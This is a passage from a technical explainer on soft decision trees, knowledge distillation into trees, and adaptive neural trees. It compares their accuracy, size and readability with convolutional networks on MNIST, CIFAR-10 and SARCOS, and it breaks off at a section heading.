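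Where the splits are not saturated, the gradient can also train whatever supplies the tree's features. A hard split would block that gradient. Karaca and Kozat (2025), in *Soft Gradient Boosting with Learnable Feature Transforms for Sequential Regression*, used it to learn a linear transformation of the features together with an ensemble of soft trees. On exchange-rate data, with 100 time steps for training, the transformation reduced the mean squared error from 0.0441 to 0.0048, compared with 0.0338 for LightGBM, a library that boosts ordinary trees.

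### Too few images at the bottom of the tree

Frosst and Hinton used MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits with 60,000 training images of 784 pixels each. A tree of depth 8 has 256 leaves, so an even division would give each leaf about 234 images. Each of the 128 splits just above the leaves would receive about 469 images but has 784 weights to learn, so over half of the tree's 255 splits would have fewer images than weights. Soft routing spreads every image over many nodes, but this helps less as the splits come closer to sending each image down a single branch. In a convolutional network, by contrast, every image can help train the same filters. Frosst and Hinton observed that soft trees typically start to overfit with fewer parameters than networks do.

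Training the tree to copy a network helps because the network's outputs contain more information than the labels. *Improving the Interpretability of Deep Neural Networks with Knowledge Distillation* (Liu, Wang and Matwin, 2018) gives the example of an image labeled "dog." The network's output might be 0.9 for dog, 0.1 for cat and almost nothing for cow or car, which also shows that the image looks a little like a cat. This extra information is valuable for a leaf that has only a few hundred images. Frosst and Hinton trained their tree on a mixture of the true labels and the network's outputs. They also noted that a network can label new images for the tree, which would directly address the shortage of images at each leaf.

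### How much the teacher helped

Distillation improved the soft tree on all three datasets. One of them, Connect4, contains positions from the board game, and the model predicts the game's outcome from each position. Another, Letter, contains numerical measurements of printed capital letters.

| Dataset | Tree depth | Soft tree trained on labels | Soft tree trained with a teacher | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
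| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | Not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% (several networks combined) |

On MNIST, training the tree to copy the network closed about half of the gap between them, but the tree still made four times as many errors as the network. On Letter, it closed only 3 points of a 17.9-point gap. On Connect4, a network that Liu and colleagues trained on their own split of the data reached 86.62%, which suggests a sizable gap remained there too.

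Ordinary trees can also learn from a network, although gradient descent can't train them. Liu and colleagues had CART predict the network's raw class scores instead of the labels. At depth 8 on MNIST, this raised the tree's accuracy from 80.07% to 81.25%, compared with 99.25% for the network. *Rectified Decision Trees* (Li, Bai and colleagues, 2020) used the network's probabilities to compute the class shares in CART's impurity measure. With no depth limit, accuracy rose from 87.55% to 88.57%, and the tree still had 5,173 nodes, down from 5,957.

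The kind of split affected accuracy much more than distillation did. At depth 8, a soft tree trained only on labels was about 14 points more accurate than an ordinary tree, while distillation added between 1 and 2.5 points to either kind of tree.

Distillation helped more on some tabular datasets. Li and colleagues used a random forest as the teacher on Adult, a census dataset, and raised a tree's accuracy from 81.86% to 86.18% while reducing its size from 7,869 nodes to 2,286. But they didn't prune any of the trees they compared, and ordinary pruning might have achieved part of this improvement without a teacher.

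### Reading a path of eight filters

Small trees for images make the strongest case for readability. The 784 weights of an MNIST split can be viewed as a picture, called a filter, that shows which pixels push the image toward the right or left branch. Frosst and Hinton show a tree of depth 4 where one of the lowest splits only has to separate threes from eights. Its filter detects ink in the two places where strokes would close a "3" into an "8." In the Connect4 tree, the first filter separates games played at the edges of the board from games played in the center. A person can learn something about the digits or the game from such filters.

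The tree that reached 96.76% is much larger. A path of depth 8 passes through eight filters with 6,272 weights in total. Each split adds up hundreds of weighted pixels, so many different combinations of ink can produce the same decision, and even a clear picture of the filter doesn't show which combination mattered for a given image. Averaging over the leaves uses all 255 filters, which have almost 200,000 weights. Frosst and Hinton found averaging slightly more accurate, but they used the answer from the most likely leaf because its explanation is much shorter.

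A short explanation can still omit most of what the tree computed. If every branch on a path of depth 8 has probability 0.9, the leaf at the end has a path probability of only 0.9⁸ = 0.43. The most likely leaf may not even be on the path that follows the more likely branch at each split. Suppose the root sends an image right with probability 0.55 and the right child splits it evenly, so each leaf there gets 0.275. If the left child sends the image to one of its leaves with probability 0.95, that leaf gets 0.45 × 0.95 = 0.43 and provides the answer, even though the right branch was more likely at the root.

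The path also explains only the tree's prediction, not the network's. Frosst and Hinton don't report fidelity, which is how often the tree gives the same output as the network, but the two models' accuracies put bounds on it. If both models were tested on the same 10,000 images, the tree made 324 errors and the network 79, so they disagreed on at least 245 images and at most 403. This disagreement is acceptable if the tree replaces the network, as Frosst and Hinton intended, but it makes the tree an unreliable guide to the network's mistakes. They also didn't test whether people could use the filters to predict or correct the tree's answers.

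Ordinary training doesn't produce simple splits, as Yang (2026) confirms in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*. Yang measured the effective number of features per split as 1/Σρⱼ², where ρⱼ is feature j's share of the total absolute weight. This equals 1 for a single feature and d for d features with equal weights. A plain soft tree effectively used 45.28 of the 64 pixels per split on 8-by-8 images of digits, and 8.94 of 13 features on a table of wine measurements.

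Yang then added a penalty that concentrates the weights on fewer features. On the digits, the effective number of features fell to 9.06 and accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.6%. On the wines, the effective number fell to 1.54, but accuracy dropped from 100% to 93.9%, or about two more errors per run on a test set of 36 wines. These results are averages over only five training runs. They show that soft trees don't need to use so many features in each split, but the penalty leaves the routing soft, so a reader still has to follow many paths at once.

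Diagrams of soft trees can hide how many features each split uses. In *Soft Decision Tree classifier*, Shamir (2025) reimplemented Frosst and Hinton's tree with a display that shows only the features with the largest weights at each split. On seven clinical datasets, soft trees of depth 3 had an average AUC of 0.87, against 0.83 for a single hard tree of the same depth. AUC is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Logistic regression, which uses one weighted sum instead of the soft tree's seven, did at least as well, with an average AUC of 0.88.

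In some medical models, the tree's output goes to another neural network, which makes the final prediction. *QDSP* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) predicts whether very premature infants will die or develop cerebral palsy, using records of 51 infants. It passes the leaf probabilities of a depth-3 soft tree and the original features to the network, and averages four such models. Tracing an infant's path through one of the trees therefore doesn't show how the network turned the leaf probabilities and features into a risk.

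### What it costs to make the tree hard

One way to restore a single path is to train a soft tree and then harden it, so that every split sends the whole input down the more likely branch. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* measures how much accuracy this loses on artificial data with two features and four classes. A soft tree trained at temperature T = 1, where T is 1/β, was 90.35% accurate, but hardening reduced this to 83.10%. Training at T = 0.01 from the start reduced the loss from hardening, but the soft tree reached only 77.55% because its splits were nearly hard before training had made them useful.

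Lowering the temperature gradually from 1 to 0.01 solved both problems. The splits had become sharp during training, so hardening the tree lowered its accuracy only from 91.85% to 91.80%. A neural network with a similar number of parameters reached 97.80%. Murthy and colleagues' direct search for oblique splits reached only 59.75% on the same data, but its tree could have at most 16 leaves, while the soft tree had 64.

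The hardened tree still has oblique splits, which are easy to inspect with two features but not with 784. Reducing each split to a single feature after training can reduce performance far more than hardening alone. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) reports that converting soft trees into hard, axis-aligned ones lowered the average score for balancing a pole on a cart from 500 to 128.

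## Adaptive neural trees: how they are built and trained

Tanno and colleagues posted the adaptive neural tree as a preprint in 2018 and presented it at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2019. The input passes through network layers on its way down the tree, so later splits and leaves work on features that earlier layers have computed, whereas every split in Frosst and Hinton's tree works on raw pixels. Training also determines the shape of the tree, which Frosst and Hinton had to fix in advance.

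### Routers, transformers and solvers

The tree has three kinds of module. A router at each inner node outputs the probability that the input goes left. A transformer on an edge computes new features from the ones it receives (it is unrelated to the language-model architecture of the same name). A solver at each leaf makes the prediction. An extra edge leads into the root, so the tree can compute features before its first split. An edge may hold several transformers in a row, or none, in which case the features pass through unchanged.

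People still choose the modules by hand for each dataset. In the largest of three versions for MNIST, each transformer is one convolutional layer with 40 filters of 5 by 5 pixels. Each router has a convolutional layer of the same size, averages each filter's responses over the image, and uses two more layers to turn the 40 averages into one probability. Each solver is a linear classifier. A path from the root to a leaf is therefore a small convolutional network that ends in a linear classifier, and two paths share all the transformers above the split where they separate.

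Earlier soft trees mostly lacked this sharing. Some already had neural networks in their splits, but each split used its features only to choose a branch, and the next split started again from the raw input. In the MNIST version, the first convolutional layer has 1,040 parameters and the second has 40,040. If three routers each had their own pair of these layers to process raw pixels, the layers would need 123,240 parameters in total, while one shared edge needs 41,080. The shared layers also learn from every image that passes through them, which eases the data shortage Frosst and Hinton encountered in the lower part of their tree. Modules far down an adaptive neural tree still learn mainly from the images that reach them.

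The leaves are also more flexible than Frosst and Hinton's fixed leaves, because a solver's answer depends on the image. The drawback is that a reader can no longer determine the prediction just from knowing which leaf an image reached, since a leaf does not stand for one class or one fixed mixture of classes.

### From router outputs to a prediction

Let xⱼ be the features that reach node j after all the transformers on the way there, and let rⱼ(xⱼ) be the router's output. The path probability of leaf l is then

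πₗ(x) = ∏ⱼ rⱼ(xⱼ)^[l is left of j] · (1 − rⱼ(xⱼ))^[l is right of j].

The product runs over the splits on the path to l, and a bracket equals 1 if its statement is true and 0 otherwise. If pₗ(y | x) is the probability that the solver at leaf l gives to answer y, the full prediction is

p(y | x) = Σₗ πₗ(x) · pₗ(y | x).

This is Jordan and Jacobs's mixture of experts, except that each expert is now a whole path of layers.

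In a hypothetical tree with three leaves, the root's router outputs 0.9 for an image, and the router at the root's left child outputs 0.2. The three solvers assign probabilities of 0.3, 0.8 and 0.1 to the image's correct class.

| Leaf | Path probability | Solver's probability for the class | Contribution | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left, left | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 | 0.3 | 0.054 | 8% |
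| Left, right | 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72 | 0.8 | 0.576 | 90% |
| Right | 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 2% |

Multi-path inference adds up the contributions and gives the class a probability of 0.64. Single-path inference goes left at the root, then right, and outputs the 0.8 from the solver it reaches. It runs only the modules on that path, whereas multi-path inference runs every module in the tree. As in Frosst and Hinton's tree, the two results get closer as the routing probabilities approach 0 or 1.

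Training always uses the multi-path prediction, even for a tree that will later predict from a single path. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct answer, here −log 0.64 = 0.45. Its derivative with respect to the weighted sum inside the root's sigmoid is the router's output minus the left branch's share of that probability, or 0.9 − 0.984 = −0.084. Gradient descent therefore pushes the root further toward the left. At the left child, the derivative is +0.11, which pushes the image further toward the right. A router becomes more decisive whenever the branch it prefers also predicts better. The solver that contributed 90% of the prediction also gets 90% of the weight when the solvers learn from this image.

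### Growing the tree one module at a time

Training starts with one transformer and one solver, which together are an ordinary small network without any splits. Once this network has been through its first training, the algorithm visits the leaves in breadth-first order, meaning level by level from the top. At each leaf it takes these steps:

1. Freeze all existing parameters.
2. Build a "split data" candidate by putting a router at the leaf and giving it two children with new solvers. The two new edges have no transformers yet.
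3. Build a "deepen transform" candidate by adding a transformer to the edge above the leaf and replacing the old solver with a new one.
4. Train only the new modules in each candidate.
5. Compare the two on held-out validation data. Keep the candidate with the lower loss if it beats the lowest loss so far, and otherwise leave the leaf as it was.

The algorithm then tests candidates at the new and deepened leaves, and growth ends when no leaf has a candidate that passes the test. Freezing the rest of the tree reduces the computation and memory needed for each trial, because the algorithm calculates gradients only for the new modules and doesn't have to store the intermediate results of the layers before them.

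An invented run shows how the decisions add up.

| Leaf visited | Lowest validation loss so far | Loss with a split | Loss with a transformer | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Root | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.61 | Deepen |
| Root | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.57 | Split |
| Left child | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.56 | Leave alone |
| Right child | 0.55 | 0.54 | 0.52 | Deepen |
| Right child | 0.52 | 0.53 | 0.53 | Leave alone |

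In the finished tree, every image goes through two transformers and then the router. Images routed left go straight to a solver, and those routed right go through a third transformer first. The six image-classification trees that Tanno and colleagues show are all lopsided like this one. Most start with a few layers of feature learning and then mainly split, though more than half also add transformers below the first split.

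Like CART, the method is greedy because it evaluates each addition on its own. A new split begins with two solvers that work on the same kind of features, so its only immediate benefit is that each solver can specialize in part of the data. If the split would help only after each branch had its own transformer, the algorithm may reject it without ever testing that combination. Tanno and colleagues chose the greedy search for simplicity and suggest that it could be combined with earlier remedies, such as merging branches or pruning the tree while it grows.

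Module size also affects the outcome, because a large transformer would often beat a small router simply by having more parameters. Tanno and colleagues therefore gave both roughly the same number of parameters. The algorithm determines the number and placement of modules, but people design the modules and choose how often the tree shrinks the image.

Ordinary networks can grow by similar choices. *Growing Networks with Autonomous Pruning* (2026) describes an earlier method, firefly neural architecture descent, that greedily chooses between splitting a neuron, adding a neuron and adding a layer. With firefly, every input uses the whole network, whereas a new router in an adaptive neural tree sends different inputs to different modules.

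### When to stop training a new module

Each candidate trains until its validation results have stopped improving for a set number of epochs, or passes through the training data. This number is called the patience, and growth is very sensitive to it. Tanno and colleagues tested three values with the smallest of their CIFAR-10 designs:

| Patience | Validation accuracy | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
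| 1 epoch | 80% | New modules trained too little, and growth ended early |
| 5 epochs | 91% | |
| 15 epochs | 87% | New modules overfitted |

If the patience is too low, the algorithm rejects useful modules before they have had time to learn. If it is too high, new modules overfit the training data, and later modules have to build on their frozen features. A patience of 5 worked consistently well on all three of the paper's datasets, but given the 11-point range, anyone applying the method to new data should probably tune this setting again.

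### Training the whole tree together

In the refinement phase, which follows growth, the algorithm unfreezes every parameter and trains all the modules together with the same loss, while the structure of the tree stays fixed. On CIFAR-10 this takes 200 epochs. Accuracy drops at first, because modules that learned separately now change together, but it ends above the best value from the growth phase in every CIFAR-10 run that Tanno and colleagues plot.

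Refinement often pushes the routers' outputs closer to 0 or 1. The derivatives in the three-leaf example suggest this would happen, since a router's preference and the quality of the preferred branch reinforce each other. Sometimes this almost empties a branch. In one CIFAR-10 tree, the probability of visiting one leaf fell to 0.09%, equivalent to four or five images in a validation set of 5,000. Removing that leaf would have almost no effect on accuracy. The tree also made fewer errors after refinement than before it.

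Frosst and Hinton treated lopsided splits as a failure and added a penalty against them. Tanno and colleagues use no such penalty and regard an empty branch as a correction of a bad split. The difference makes sense because the two trees have different kinds of leaves. If a split in Frosst and Hinton's tree sends everything one way, the tree loses half of the fixed answers below that split. An adaptive neural tree loses much less because the solver at each leaf can tell all the classes apart by itself. But refinement can only empty branches, not add them, so it can't recover a useful split that was rejected during the growth phase.

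On a single graphics processor, growth took between 0.7 and 1.3 hours for the three CIFAR-10 designs, and refinement took between 0.8 and 1.5 hours. The largest tree took 2.8 hours in total. All-CNN, a convolutional network with a fixed design and about as many parameters as that tree, took 1.1 hours. These times are for single runs and exclude the time spent choosing the modules and the patience setting.

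### The family of neural trees

Researchers began to combine trees and networks around 1990. One early design, Ishwar Sethi's entropy net, is a finished decision tree converted into a three-layer network. The first layer has a neuron for each split. The second has a neuron for each leaf, which responds only if every test on the path gives the result that leads to that leaf. The third joins the leaves that give the same class. Other researchers put small networks inside the tree, an idea that Ojha and Nicosia (2022), in *Backpropagation Neural Tree*, trace to papers from 1990 and 1993.

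Li, Song and colleagues (2022) survey three decades of work on combining decision trees with neural networks. In some of it, the tree and the network remain separate models, and one helps to design or explain the other. In other work, a network uses a hierarchy of classes, such as dogs and cats under animals, but has no branches to choose between. They reserve the name "neural decision tree" for single models that have both a class hierarchy and branches, and for trees with solvers at their leaves, which don't need a class hierarchy. Adaptive neural trees are neural decision trees in this sense.

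Some models called neural trees don't route inputs. Ojha and Nicosia's model is a sparse, tree-shaped network in which no path is a series of decisions. The input features enter at the leaves, each inner node is a neuron that combines its children's outputs, and the root produces the answer.

Tanno and colleagues compare their design with eleven earlier ones on three properties: whether the tree learns features along its paths, whether its routers learn features, and whether the method grows the tree. Alberto Suárez and James Lutsko's 1999 method grew a soft tree, but each split used a single feature. Ozan İrsoy and colleagues grew soft trees with learned splits in 2012, and Samuel Rota Bulò and Peter Kontschieder put small networks in the splits in 2014. These trees still used features only to choose a branch. In *Deep Neural Decision Forests* (2015), Kontschieder, Fiterau and colleagues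 placed a full convolutional network before the first split but fixed the shape of the trees in advance.

| Neural tree | Learned features along paths | Learned features in routers | Grown structure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jordan and Jacobs, 1994 | No | Yes | No |
| Suárez and Lutsko, 1999 | No | No | Yes |
| İrsoy and colleagues, 2012 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rota Bulò and Kontschieder, 2014 | No | Yes | Yes |
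| Kontschieder and colleagues, 2015 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frosst and Hinton, 2017 | No | Yes | No |
| Tanno and colleagues, 2019 | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The column for routers uses a loose standard, since it counts even Jordan and Jacobs's linear gates as learned features. Adaptive neural trees are new because they combine the other two properties. None of the eleven earlier designs both learns features along its paths and grows its structure.

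### Deep neural decision forests

Kontschieder and colleagues won the Marr Prize at the 2015 International Conference on Computer Vision for showing that trees could replace a deep network's final classifier. The last layer of such a network normally has one output per class, but in a deep neural decision forest each output controls one split. An input x goes left at split n with probability σ(fₙ(x)), where fₙ(x) is the output assigned to that split and σ is the sigmoid function. The leaves hold fixed distributions, as in Frosst and Hinton's tree, and the forest averages the predictions of its trees.

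Training alternates between the leaves and the network. With the network held fixed, finding the best leaf distributions is a convex problem, so there are no inferior local solutions to get stuck in. Let qₗ(y) be the probability that leaf l gives to class y, and let P(y | x) be the tree's averaged prediction. The update is

new qₗ(y) ∝ Σ qₗ(y) · πₗ(x) / P(y | x),

summed over the training examples x that belong to class y. Suppose an image shows a "3," and a tree with two leaves reaches them with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. If the leaves give "3" probabilities of 0.5 and 0.9, the tree's prediction for "3" is 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58. The first leaf gets 69% of the credit for this image and the second gets 31%. A leaf's new distribution is the credit it has collected for each class, divided by its total credit. Twenty rounds of this were enough in all the experiments. The method then trains the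 network by gradient descent for one epoch, using one randomly chosen tree for each small batch of images, and returns to the leaves.

Kontschieder and colleagues added such forests to GoogLeNet, a leading image classifier of the time, and tested the combined model on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They measured top-5 error, the share of images whose correct class is not among the model's five highest-ranked classes. Seven networks with forests, each given one crop per image, together had an error of 6.38%. The best GoogLeNet result was 6.67%, using seven networks and 144 crops per image.

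Described as an adaptive neural tree, the forest has nearly all of GoogLeNet as one huge transformer before the root, linear routers, and no computation on the edges below the root. This gives every split excellent features but does little to make the model readable. Li and colleagues object in their survey that the explanation starts only after the network has processed the image, so it doesn't cover the whole process from pixels to prediction. The forest also averages many trees, so there is no single path to follow.

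In the survey's own experiments on CIFAR-10, Li and colleagues trained the same tree with three kinds of leaves. Solvers were far more accurate than fixed distributions. Fixed distributions did better when they were set separately, as Kontschieder and colleagues do, than when gradient descent trained them together with everything else. Li and colleagues attribute the solvers' advantage to their ability to correct for imprecise routing. With fixed leaves, every router has to sort images into the right classes.

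### What later work changed

Some later methods keep the growth phase but change which leaf grows next. Tanno and colleagues' algorithm tries two additions at every leaf in a set order. The method in *Deep Trees for (Un)structured Data* (2024) picks the leaf with the highest loss among those that receive enough data, trains a subtree with one split, and attaches it there. It doesn't compare all possible splits, which would be impractical for soft trees. A poor choice of leaf also does less harm than in a hard tree, since a soft split can learn to reproduce the leaf it replaced.

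Copying the old leaf into both children ensures that the tree loses nothing when it grows, but it can also stop the new split from ever learning. *Four Ways to Grow a Classifier* (Temel, 2026) proves this. If a router sends a share g of an input to one child and 1 − g to the other, and the children predict Q₁ and Q₂, their combined prediction is g · Q₁ + (1 − g) · Q₂. Its derivative with respect to g is Q₁ − Q₂, which is zero when the children are identical. If g is also exactly one half for every input, both children receive the same gradient and stay identical, so the router's gradient stays zero.

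Temel grew soft trees with fixed leaf distributions this way, one level at a time, to a depth of four. On 13 datasets with two classes, the flaw did not reduce accuracy on average compared with training the full tree from scratch, because the two leaves of the original tree were already enough. On seven datasets with more classes, it reduced accuracy by 40.2 percentage points. Slightly changing the two copies solved the problem, and neither the size nor the direction of the change made much difference. On a set of handwritten digits, accuracy rose from 36.9% to 92.1%, compared with 92.5% for a tree trained from scratch. After Temel fixed the same fault in a method that splits one leaf at a time, the method's trees had only 23% as many splits as a complete tree and came within 2.3 points of its accuracy.

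Tanno and colleagues give each child a new solver instead of a copy of the old one, so their method doesn't use the faulty construction. But anyone who reused the old solver to speed up growth would have to make the children differ or start with a router whose output varies with the input.

In *Self-born Wiring for Neural Trees*, Chen, Mao and colleagues (2021) abandoned tree growth, arguing that choosing modules greedily leads to poor local solutions and hardly scales to datasets like ImageNet. Their method, SeBoW, instead starts with the architecture of a large convolutional network and cuts it down to a tree. For CIFAR-10, it divides the network into four successive sections and splits their filters into one, two, four and eight equal groups, respectively. Routers connect each group to the groups in the next section, and the method selects a single parent for each later group so that the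 result is a tree. It trains all the groups and connections together, removes groups that receive less than half of an equal share of the routing probability, and trains the remaining tree again from scratch.

SeBoW's search took 1.8 hours to produce a CIFAR-10 tree, compared with 3.2 hours to grow the largest adaptive neural tree on the same type of graphics processor. SeBoW's tree was also more accurate, reaching 93.45% with 1.0 million parameters, compared with 91.69% with 1.4 million. Only 0.9 points of this improvement come from the tree's branches. In one of Chen and colleagues' control experiments, the search produced a chain of layers with no branches, which reached 92.55% with 0.6 million parameters. This chain beat the adaptive neural tree probably in part because SeBoW's layers use batch normalization, which rescales the values inside a network and usually makes training easier.

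On harder data, the search can produce a model with no branches. The best SeBoW model for CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, was a single chain with an accuracy of 74.59%. Li and colleagues report that SeBoW's search often ends in a single chain, and when they ran a similar search on CIFAR-10, the single chain was the most accurate of the models they compared. They suspect that a plain network is enough for these tasks and that branches only make it harder to train. Tanno and colleagues, using their own modules, found instead that trees without routers made more errors. Neither method's loss favors branches for making a model readable, so branches remain only if they also improve the predictions.

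## Adaptive neural trees: accuracy, size and readability as measured

In 2019, Tanno and colleagues reported tests of adaptive neural trees on one regression task and two image datasets. On the images, the trees made far fewer errors than other trees and about as many as plain convolutional networks of similar size. Most of this accuracy came from the features the trees learned. The branches, which are the part of the model a person might be able to follow, reduced the error by only about one percentage point on color photographs, the hardest of the three tasks.

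For each dataset, Tanno and colleagues set aside 10% of the training data for validation, used it to choose the best model, and then measured its error on a separate test set.

### A robot arm and a leaked test set

The regression task used SARCOS, a dataset recorded from a robot arm with seven joints. The model predicts the torque (turning force) at each joint from the position, velocity and acceleration of all seven, 21 numbers in total. With multi-path inference, the adaptive neural tree had a mean squared error of 1.384. Boosted trees, which are an ensemble, came close at 1.444, while the best plain network reached 2.129 and a single decision tree 3.708. With single-path inference, which gives a reader one path to follow, the adaptive tree's error rose by 11% to 1.542, worse than that of the boosted trees.

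These numbers are probably unreliable. In DataRobot's *Running Code and Failed Models*, Rajiv Shah reported that 4,445 of the 4,449 rows in the SARCOS test set also appear in the training data. A model can therefore do well on the test by memorizing its training examples, and Shah thought this partly explained deep learning models' very low errors on SARCOS. The data repository OpenML omits the original test set for this reason (*sarcos*, 2022). Tanno and colleagues took their data from the same website as OpenML and list a test set of 4,449 rows, so the same overlap almost certainly affects their results.

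The leak affects every model in the comparison but gives the largest advantage to those that memorize best. A 4% lead over boosted trees is therefore weak evidence of better accuracy, and even the larger lead over plain networks needs retesting on clean data.

### Handwritten digits with few active parameters

On MNIST, the largest of three adaptive neural trees misclassified 64 of the 10,000 test digits, or 69 with single-path inference. LeNet-5, a classic convolutional network that Tanno and colleagues trained in the same way, misclassified 82 and had four times as many parameters. A random forest of 200 trees misclassified 321. The adaptive neural tree was clearly more accurate than the forest, but its 18 fewer errors than LeNet-5 could be due to chance.

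The smallest version has only five filters in each convolutional layer, and a digit's path from root to leaf uses 7,956 parameters on average. A linear classifier on the raw pixels has almost as many, 7,840, but misclassifies 7.91% of the digits, compared with 1.68% for the tree.

To find out how much of this improvement came from the convolutions, Tanno and colleagues widened one path from the tree into a plain network with as many parameters as the tree. Its error was 4.55%. Convolutions therefore account for about 3.4 points of the improvement. Sending different digits down different paths accounts for the other 2.9, which is the paper's best evidence that branches can be useful.

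The comparison favors the tree in two ways. It counts only the parameters on one path, although the whole tree stores 39,670. It also understates the tree's computation, because a convolutional layer uses each weight at hundreds of positions in the image. The tree's first layer has 125 filter weights, but applying them everywhere a 5-by-5 filter fits takes 72,000 multiplications, nine times as many as the entire linear classifier needs.

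### CIFAR-10 in 2019 and now

CIFAR-10 contains 60,000 photographs in ten classes, including cats, ships and trucks. The table compares the most accurate adaptive neural tree, version A, with models that were well known in 2019.

| Model | Test error | Operations per image |
|---|---|---|
| Random forest (2,000 trees) | 50.17% | Not reported |
| gcForest (random forests stacked in layers) | 38.22% | Not reported |
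| All-CNN (plain convolutional network) | 8.71% | 245 million |
| Adaptive neural tree, version A | 8.31% | 254 million |
| Version A, started from pretrained weights | 6.72% | Not reported |
| ResNet-110 | 6.43% | 256 million |
| DenseNet | 3.74% | 9,388 million |

Version A made less than a quarter of gcForest's errors. Its lead over All-CNN is only 40 photographs out of 10,000, which random variation in the test set could easily produce. ResNet-110, with about the same number of operations as the tree, made almost a quarter fewer errors. DenseNet did much better still, but it needed 37 times as many operations. (The operation counts for these two networks come from other papers, which may count slightly differently.)

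Tanno and colleagues built the tree only from simple layers, which put it at a disadvantage. They expected the newer kinds of layer in ResNet and DenseNet to work in a tree too. They also found that the training method limited the tree's accuracy. When they started the routers and transformers with weights from a trained network without branches, the error fell from 8.31% to 6.72%.

By 2020, Google's Vision Transformer, an image classifier pretrained on hundreds of millions of other pictures, had reached about 99.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The 2019 results are still useful for comparing small models built from similar parts, but they don't show how a neural tree would compare with a current image classifier.

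Better layers made later neural trees more accurate but didn't always give them more branches. When Chen and colleagues applied their SeBoW method to the layers of ResNet-18, their most accurate model reached 95.31% on CIFAR-10. One path through that model used all 9.6 million of its parameters, so it was a single chain with no branches.

### How much the branches contribute

Tanno and colleagues also trained two reduced forms of version A. In the first, the growth procedure could add transformers but no routers, which produced a plain network. In the second, they removed the transformers, so every router and solver worked directly on the pixels.

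| Form of version A | CIFAR-10 error |
|---|---|
| Complete tree | 8.31% |
| Without routers | 9.29% |
| Without transformers | 39.29% |

The neural tree was no better than gcForest when it had no learned features on its edges. Removing its branches instead made it misclassify only 98 more photographs out of 10,000. The benefit of branching is small but probably real, since the gap is almost 1 percentage point and the standard error of that difference, from the choice of test images, is about 0.4 points. Tanno and colleagues give only one figure per model, which doesn't show how much results vary between training runs, but when Chen and colleagues trained similar trees three times each, the reported spread was less than 0.2 points.

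Removing the transformers is a more severe change than removing the routers, because it leaves each solver as a linear classifier on raw pixels, which recognizes photographs very poorly. The routers keep their convolutional layers but can use them only to choose a branch. The extra 31 points of error therefore come largely from weak leaves, and comparing them with the one-point benefit of routers doesn't show that learned features are 31 times as valuable as branches in general. The routers' benefit may also come partly from size, since routers and additional leaves add parameters.

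Branches helped more in the small MNIST tree, where they reduced the error from 4.55% to 1.68%. This is probably because a path with five filters per layer can't classify all ten digits well, so it does better when it receives only some of them. A path with 128 filters per layer can classify photographs from all ten classes by itself. This would also explain why Chen and colleagues' larger models sometimes did best without any branches.

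Branching early also has a drawback. Li and colleagues point out in *A Survey of Neural Trees* that a router near the root has to choose a branch before the tree has computed good features. A plain network doesn't have to make any decision until its last layer.

### Smaller paths but nearly the same computation

One promised advantage of a tree is conditional computation, which means running only the parts of a model that a given input needs. Single-path inference in version A uses 1.0 million of the 1.4 million parameters, nearly 30% fewer, but performs only 4% fewer operations. Chen and colleagues later measured the speed of two versions and of VGG-13, a plain convolutional network, on a graphics processor.

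| Version | Error, all paths / one path | Parameters, all / one | Operations, all / one | Speed relative to VGG-13, all / one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8.31% / 8.32% | 1.4M / 1.0M | 254M / 243M | 0.62 / 0.64 |
| B | 9.15% / 9.18% | 0.9M / 0.6M | 163M / 149M | 1.35 / 1.39 |
| C | 9.31% / 9.34% | 0.7M / 0.5M | 66M / 61M | Not measured |

The parameter and operation counts differ so much because a convolutional layer uses the same weights at every position, so a larger image requires more operations. A typical layer in version A has 147,456 weights, which takes 151 million multiplications on a 32 by 32 grid and 9.4 million on an 8 by 8 grid. The tree shrinks the grid after every transformer, so the layers near the root, which every photograph passes through, need by far the most operations. If the first transformer keeps the image at full size, it accounts for more than half of the tree's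 operations before the image reaches a router. Single-path inference skips branches lower down, where layers need fewer operations.

Following one path made versions A and B only 3 to 4% faster when timed, which confirms that the saving is small. VGG-13 ran about 1.6 times as fast as version A, although it has 20 times as many parameters and needs almost as many operations. A graphics processor is fastest when it performs the same operations on many images at once. Li and colleagues note that hard routing gives up some of this parallelism, because different images need different branches.

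Single-path inference doesn't reduce storage either, because the next image may use a branch that the current one skipped. Version B is more practical than version A if speed matters, since it runs more than twice as fast and its error is less than one point higher. But the speedup comes from its smaller layers, which would speed up a plain network too.

Tanno and colleagues also list operation counts for MNIST, but at least one is wrong. They give LeNet-5 431,000 parameters and only 231,000 operations per image, which is too few because the network has to use every parameter at least once.

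### Training on fewer photographs

Growing a tree should help when data is scarce, because the procedure can stop before the model becomes too large. Tanno and colleagues tested this by training on subsets of CIFAR-10 ranging from 50 photographs to the full 45,000. Larger subsets generally produced larger trees. All-CNN, whose size was fixed and larger than that of any of the trees, overfitted on the small subsets. The trees' advantage over All-CNN and a linear classifier grew as the data shrank, to as much as 13 points.

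The trees benefited from more labeled data than the size of the training set suggests. Every model used the same validation set of 5,000 labeled photographs, while the smallest training set had only 50. For All-CNN, the validation set was used only to pick the best trained model, but for the trees it also determined whether to add each router or transformer. Someone with only 50 labeled photographs couldn't make these decisions nearly as reliably, and someone with 5,050 would probably use most of them for training.

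The comparison also doesn't isolate the benefit of branches. All-CNN was one large network with a fixed design, and a smaller network might have overfitted less. A better control would be a network that grows by adding layers but never splits. The results show that matching a model's size to the amount of data helps, but this can be done without a tree.

### Following a photograph through the tree

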